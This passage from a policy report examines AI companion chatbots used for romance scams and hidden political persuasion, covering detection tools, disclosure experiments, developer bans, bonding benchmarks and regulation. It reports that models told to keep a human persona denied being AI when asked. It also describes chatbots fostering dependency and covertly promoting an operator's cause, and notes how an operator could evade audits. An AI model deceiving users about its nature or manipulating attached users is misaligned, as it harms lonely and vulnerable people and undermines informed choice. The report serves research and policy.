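| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The tools flagged romance-baiting conversations only by mistake. For example, OpenAI's tool classified a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard caught the tax scams because they are short, urgent and threatening. The other two tools mainly look for abusive language, so they missed every kind of scam.

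These tools were not built to detect courtship, and the conversations stopped before the theft, so the result is only limited evidence against them. A filter that flagged "How did the interview go?" would also flag ordinary messages between friends. Whether the question is part of a scam depends on who is asking and what they do weeks later, which a tool that checks one message at a time cannot detect. Political influence is even harder to catch this way, because a remark that the mayor seems out of her depth is an ordinary opinion and looks the same whether it is the first such remark or the fortieth.

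### What detection over whole conversations would need

Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows a conversation over weeks and looks for patterns such as unusually fast-growing intimacy followed by requests for money. The software would need the full conversation, which is difficult to get when scammers move their targets from one app to another. Its developers would also need many ordinary romantic conversations for comparison, or it would learn to flag those too.

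An AI companion with a political goal may never bring up money, and friends also change the subject to politics, so the pattern should be easier to see across many users than within one conversation. Suppose a fair companion favours the mayor in half of the conversations that mention her, and one with a hidden goal favours her in 60%. In ten such conversations, the fair companion would favour her six or more times 38% of the time, so a single user could hardly tell the two apart. In 1,000 such conversations, the fair companion would almost never favour her 600 times.

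Auditors could hold those 1,000 conversations themselves, using test accounts with a balanced mix of political views, so they wouldn't need to read anyone's private chats. A lean towards the mayor could come from the model's training rather than the operator's instructions, so the auditors would also have to test the same model without those instructions. A careful operator could still evade detection by targeting only users in marginal constituencies, or only those who had been chatting for months.

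### A label changed nothing, but revealing the instructions did

If software can't reliably detect the influence, a warning might help users resist it. The simplest warning is to tell users they are talking to an AI, but models can fail to disclose this even when asked. Gressel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked them directly whether they were AI. The models kept up the persona every time. Newer models may behave differently.

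The researchers suggest that users who suspect a partner is an AI could set a task that people do better than AI, such as certain counting puzzles. This could help on a dating app, but any particular puzzle will probably stop working as models improve. It also wouldn't help people who already know their companion is an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each rated one of 60 policies, chatted with a bot that argued for it, and rated it again. Chatbots had already proved persuasive on all 60 policies. Everyone was told that the bot came from a campaign promoting the policy. The bot was instructed to persuade with facts and not to reveal this goal.

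One group saw no label. A second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. A third group's card also quoted the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

The bot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it because at least 98% of every group knew they were chatting with an AI.

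Revealing the instructions to participants cut the shift to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the bot about 5 points colder, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

The election experiments described earlier could not show whether such a warning helps. It apparently does, but about half of the effect remains even when people have read the bot's instructions.

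### Why a companion is a harder case

The disclosure appeared minutes before a short chat about one policy. Someone using a companion app might see a disclosure when installing it in January, then hear about the mayor in June, in a conversation that started out about dinner. A notice that appeared whenever politics came up would be better timed, but users might soon stop reading it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that repeated exposure could weaken a disclosure's effect.

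Attachment could change the result in either direction. A user who has confided in a companion for a year might trust it despite the notice, or might feel far more betrayed than someone who has just met a campaign's bot. The participants also knew from the start that a campaign was involved. A companion's user would not, so the disclosure would reveal more and could have a larger effect.

It is also unclear which part of the disclosure worked. The card revealed the bot's aim, its method and its orders to hide the aim, and learning of those orders may have made people especially suspicious. A campaign that had given no such orders might lose less influence through disclosure.

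The most serious problem is that operators would write the disclosures. An operator that secretly took money from the tram's builder would have no reason to admit it, and a false statement that the companion has no political instructions could make users trust the companion more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Campaigns also risk a backlash

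Operators may have a reason to avoid political chatbots even if the chatbots work. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, and asked them to judge it. The contact concerned an issue they cared about, came from either a person or a chatbot, and aimed either to inform or to persuade.

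In both countries, people found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a person, and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also expected it to do less good, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Openly persuasive contact also drew more negative reactions of this kind than informative contact did, whether it came from a person or a chatbot.

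But these participants judged a description, and people may react differently to a conversation they enjoy. The backlash also depends on people knowing what the campaign is doing, so a campaign that uses a companion chatbot with a hidden goal avoids the backlash until someone exposes that goal. This could push campaigns towards secrecy unless exposure is likely and damaging.

### What developers forbid, and whom they ban

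Developers can also cut off operators who misuse their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes bans on accounts behind scams and covert influence operations. One group, probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Its social media adverts targeted men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and led them to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them on to Telegram. There, the men received both automated replies and messages from scam workers using ChatGPT, and a "mentor" pressed them to pay for a series of tasks.

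The group also used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to produce daily reports estimating how much money the group could take from each target. In isolated cases, users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Such material is much more incriminating than the flirting, and a dating app would never see it. A developer is therefore much more likely to catch an operator who uses its model for the whole business than one who uses it only to chat.

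OpenAI's policies prohibit fraud and scams. The group's messages suggested that it had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify how much it had earned. A ban doesn't show that a scam has ended, since the group could open new accounts or switch to another model.

A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, which may have caused some delay, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead anyway. The reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers.

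OpenAI also banned accounts that impersonated lawyers and American law enforcement and offered to get scam victims' money back for a fee. The accounts used AI-generated bar association cards to carry out the same trick as in Whitty's re-victimisation stage.

All these bans protect the public from a developer's customers. They don't help if the developer itself gives its chatbot a political goal, because nobody can ban the developer. Protecting the public in that case requires outside tests or a law.

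### Tests of how readily a chatbot bonds

Several research groups have built benchmarks (standard tests) of how chatbots respond to users who become attached. For one of these, INTIMA, Kaffee and colleagues based the test messages on 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with AI. Separate labels record whether each reply flatters the user, claims human feelings, tries to prolong the chat or suggests that the AI is better than other people. Other labels record healthier responses, such as pointing the user towards a friend. But each test is a single message, so it can't show whether a chatbot gives way gradually over a conversation.

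*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in conversations of up to 12 turns. An AI played one of four users, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree who began with small talk. In most conversations, the user then treated the chatbot as a person, became attached to it or came to depend on it, and kept pushing even if it objected. Another AI scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0 to 3, where 0 meant the reply kept a boundary, 1 meant it was neutral and 3 meant it actively encouraged the bond. The table gives average scores over 800 conversations, including some ordinary ones without this pressure.

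| Developer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.14 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 0.39 | GPT-5: 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.80 | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82 | Older Grok Fast: 0.99 |

Models from the same developer scored much more alike than models from different developers. Singh and colleagues infer that the later stages of training, in which a developer shapes a model's manner, matter more than its size. This inference is plausible, but developers differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not retrain a model to check it. If it is correct, developers could choose to reduce this behaviour.

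The ranking of the eight models is more reliable than their scores. The main judge was an Anthropic model, but a second judge from OpenAI ranked the models almost identically. However, the highest score was seven times the lowest under the first judge and only 2.4 times under the second. The judges also disagreed on 10 of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of pressure had made a particular model worse. Developers have since released newer models.

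Neither benchmark measures political influence, and a good score on one may be a poor predictor of performance on the other. Grok scored worst here, but it was among the chatbots least likely to go along with extremist ideas in the ISD study.

### Would a colder chatbot be safer?

The four-week British trial shows that developers can reduce a chatbot's warmth in a way users can't undo, which should limit attachment. The effect on persuasion is much less certain, because warmth alone made the chatbot less persuasive in the flood-barrier experiment, and a cold companion with a political goal could still make many arguments for it.

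Reducing warmth would also hurt users who value it, some of whom have few other people to talk to. A narrower approach would keep the companion friendly but stop it from using the bond to pressure users. Developers could train it not to sound hurt when a user disagrees about a candidate, and not to suggest that the user's friends don't understand them. Both behaviors are warning signs of fraud and grooming that also apply here, and a companion can be good company without them. Researchers could check for them using test conversations like those in CoMPASS, if they added a user who disagrees about politics.

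### What the law covers

The table shows how far current rules apply to each of the three cases. The entries are interpretations, because no known case has tested these rules on an AI companion with a political goal.

| Rules | Disguised chatbot | Companion with a hidden goal | Unintended reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, if software sends the messages | Requires an AI notice, but probably not the goal | No |
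| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Rarely |
| EU political advertising rules | Not designed for chatbots | Not designed for chatbots | No |
| California and New York companion laws | Require an AI notice | Do not require the goal | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Require an AI notice | Partly, through a ban on emotional manipulation | Partly, through a ban on excessive catering to users |

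Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets this duty, although they don't bind the courts. One clear notice is usually enough, but companion chatbots will probably need periodic reminders because users may become attached. A chatbot must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks, which the models in the persona test failed to do.

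The labelling duty in Article 50(1) has gaps that matter for dating apps. It falls on whoever provides the finished chatbot, and the European Commission only encourages the developer of the underlying model to help. A scammer who builds a fake suitor on someone else's model could therefore be legally responsible for labelling it. The duty does not apply if a scam worker reviews the AI's replies and sends them personally. It also does not cover simple rule-based replies, which might have exempted the Tinder bot of 2017.

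An AI notice doesn't reveal a hidden goal, but the guidelines also require AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating, to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. If a regulator treated a companion that promotes a tram line as an agent of the tram's builder, the companion would have to name the builder. But this reading is a stretch, because the passage seems to concern assistants that contact other people for their user.

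Article 5 bans some manipulative AI altogether, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, launches or uses the AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
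- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

A companion that secretly promotes the tram could meet the first three conditions. The Commission counts damage to how people form opinions as part of the third. Lawful persuasion is exempt, but Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that it must be transparent and respect people's autonomy, and a paid, hidden promotion is not transparent.

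The fourth condition is the obstacle, because the main harms the European Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, though wider damage to society can add to them. A widower who votes for a tram he would otherwise have opposed has suffered none of these. A regulator could argue that swinging an election harms a whole town, but it would have to show that such harm was likely. Article 5 therefore applies much more readily to romance-baiting, where victims lose their savings, than to political influence.

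A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The list does not include loneliness, although many lonely people are also old or poor. Krook (2025) doubts that the Act will prevent the harms of prolonged interaction with chatbots, even though it covers significant harms that build up over time.

The EU's political advertising rules come closest to requiring disclosure of intent. Advertisers must label political adverts, name the sponsor and, if they used personal data for targeting, explain the main reasons someone was shown the advert. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the rules don't govern AI chatbots but would be a better model for regulating persuasive AI than a label stating that content is AI-generated. A campaign might still have to declare a paid message inside a companion app as an advert, but an opinion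 that comes up in conversation looks nothing like an advert.

### Companion laws in America and China

American laws on companion chatbots mainly address the risk that users will mistake a chatbot for a human, and risks to vulnerable users. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. It requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, along with safety procedures and extra protection for minors. Users can enforce the law themselves by suing for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. However, a hidden political goal doesn't by itself violate the law.

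New York's law requires operators to remind users during long conversations that the companion is not human, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, but it doesn't require them to reveal a political goal. An older California law, from 2019, addresses political influence more directly. It forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity and deceiving them about the content. That could cover a chatbot posing as a person, but not a companion that admits it is software.

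China's rules regulate the relationship itself much more closely. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not cater excessively to users, encourage emotional dependency or damage users' real relationships. Nor may they use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' rights and interests. They must also let users leave at once, which addresses the way several Western apps manipulate users who try to say goodbye.

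On paper, China's ban on emotional manipulation could cover a companion that pressures a user about politics, and its ban on excessive catering to users could cover sycophancy. But the same rules forbid content that undermines state power or violates "socialist core values", so they restrict political influence the government opposes and offer little protection against influence it wants. They apply to services for the public in China, so they would not protect voters abroad. The usual maximum fine is about $15,000, or $30,000 if someone's life or health suffers. That is trivial for a large company, so the power to suspend a service is a more serious threat.

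### Free speech

China's rules illustrate a common objection to regulating political chatbots, which is that a government able to define manipulation can use the definition against its opponents. A law that limited what a companion chatbot may argue about a candidate would restrict political speech, and users also have an interest in hearing those arguments. Some would also object to forcing operators to publish the instructions they give their chatbots, since newspapers don't have to publish their editors' memos.

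This is a good argument against policing opinions, but a weaker one against requiring disclosure of a secret payment or an instruction to favour a candidate. Disclosure would still leave the operator free to promote the tram and the user free to listen. Countries that require political adverts to name their sponsors already accept this compromise. Also, only the user sees what a companion writes to them, whereas newspaper readers can compare their copies.

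A drawback of disclosure is that it reduces the influence of good arguments as well as bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to explain major problems to the public, and a notice could make people resist accurate information. If the tram would shorten the widower's trip to hospital, he might reject a true claim because of who paid for it. He would still be better able to judge the claim than someone who didn't know about the payment.

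### Private chats and models that anyone can run

Monitoring whole conversations would threaten the privacy that makes people willing to confide. The software would have to process remarks about affairs, illnesses and debts, and a system that looked for political influence could easily produce a record of each user's political views, which a government or a hacker could misuse. This is a strong reason to prefer test accounts and inspections of the operator's instructions, which reveal what the companion does without exposing its users. Companies could also look for signs of fraud in the accounts of business customers, as OpenAI did with the fake dating service, without scanning every user's conversations.

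Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. An operator can then remove its safeguards and add a persona, and the developer has no account to ban. The British researchers adjusted the warmth of a downloaded model, and an operator with similar skills could do the same. Article 50 still applies to chatbots built on open models, but to enforce it a regulator must first find the person running the chatbot, which may be impossible when the operation is secret and foreign.

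Someone who runs a model on a private server still has to reach people through an app store, a dating site or adverts. The companies that provide these channels can check who is behind an app even if they have no control over the model. China's rules already require app stores to confirm that a companion service has completed its safety assessment before listing it. A democracy could adopt a version that requires the app's owner to identify itself and declare any political clients, whichever model the app uses.
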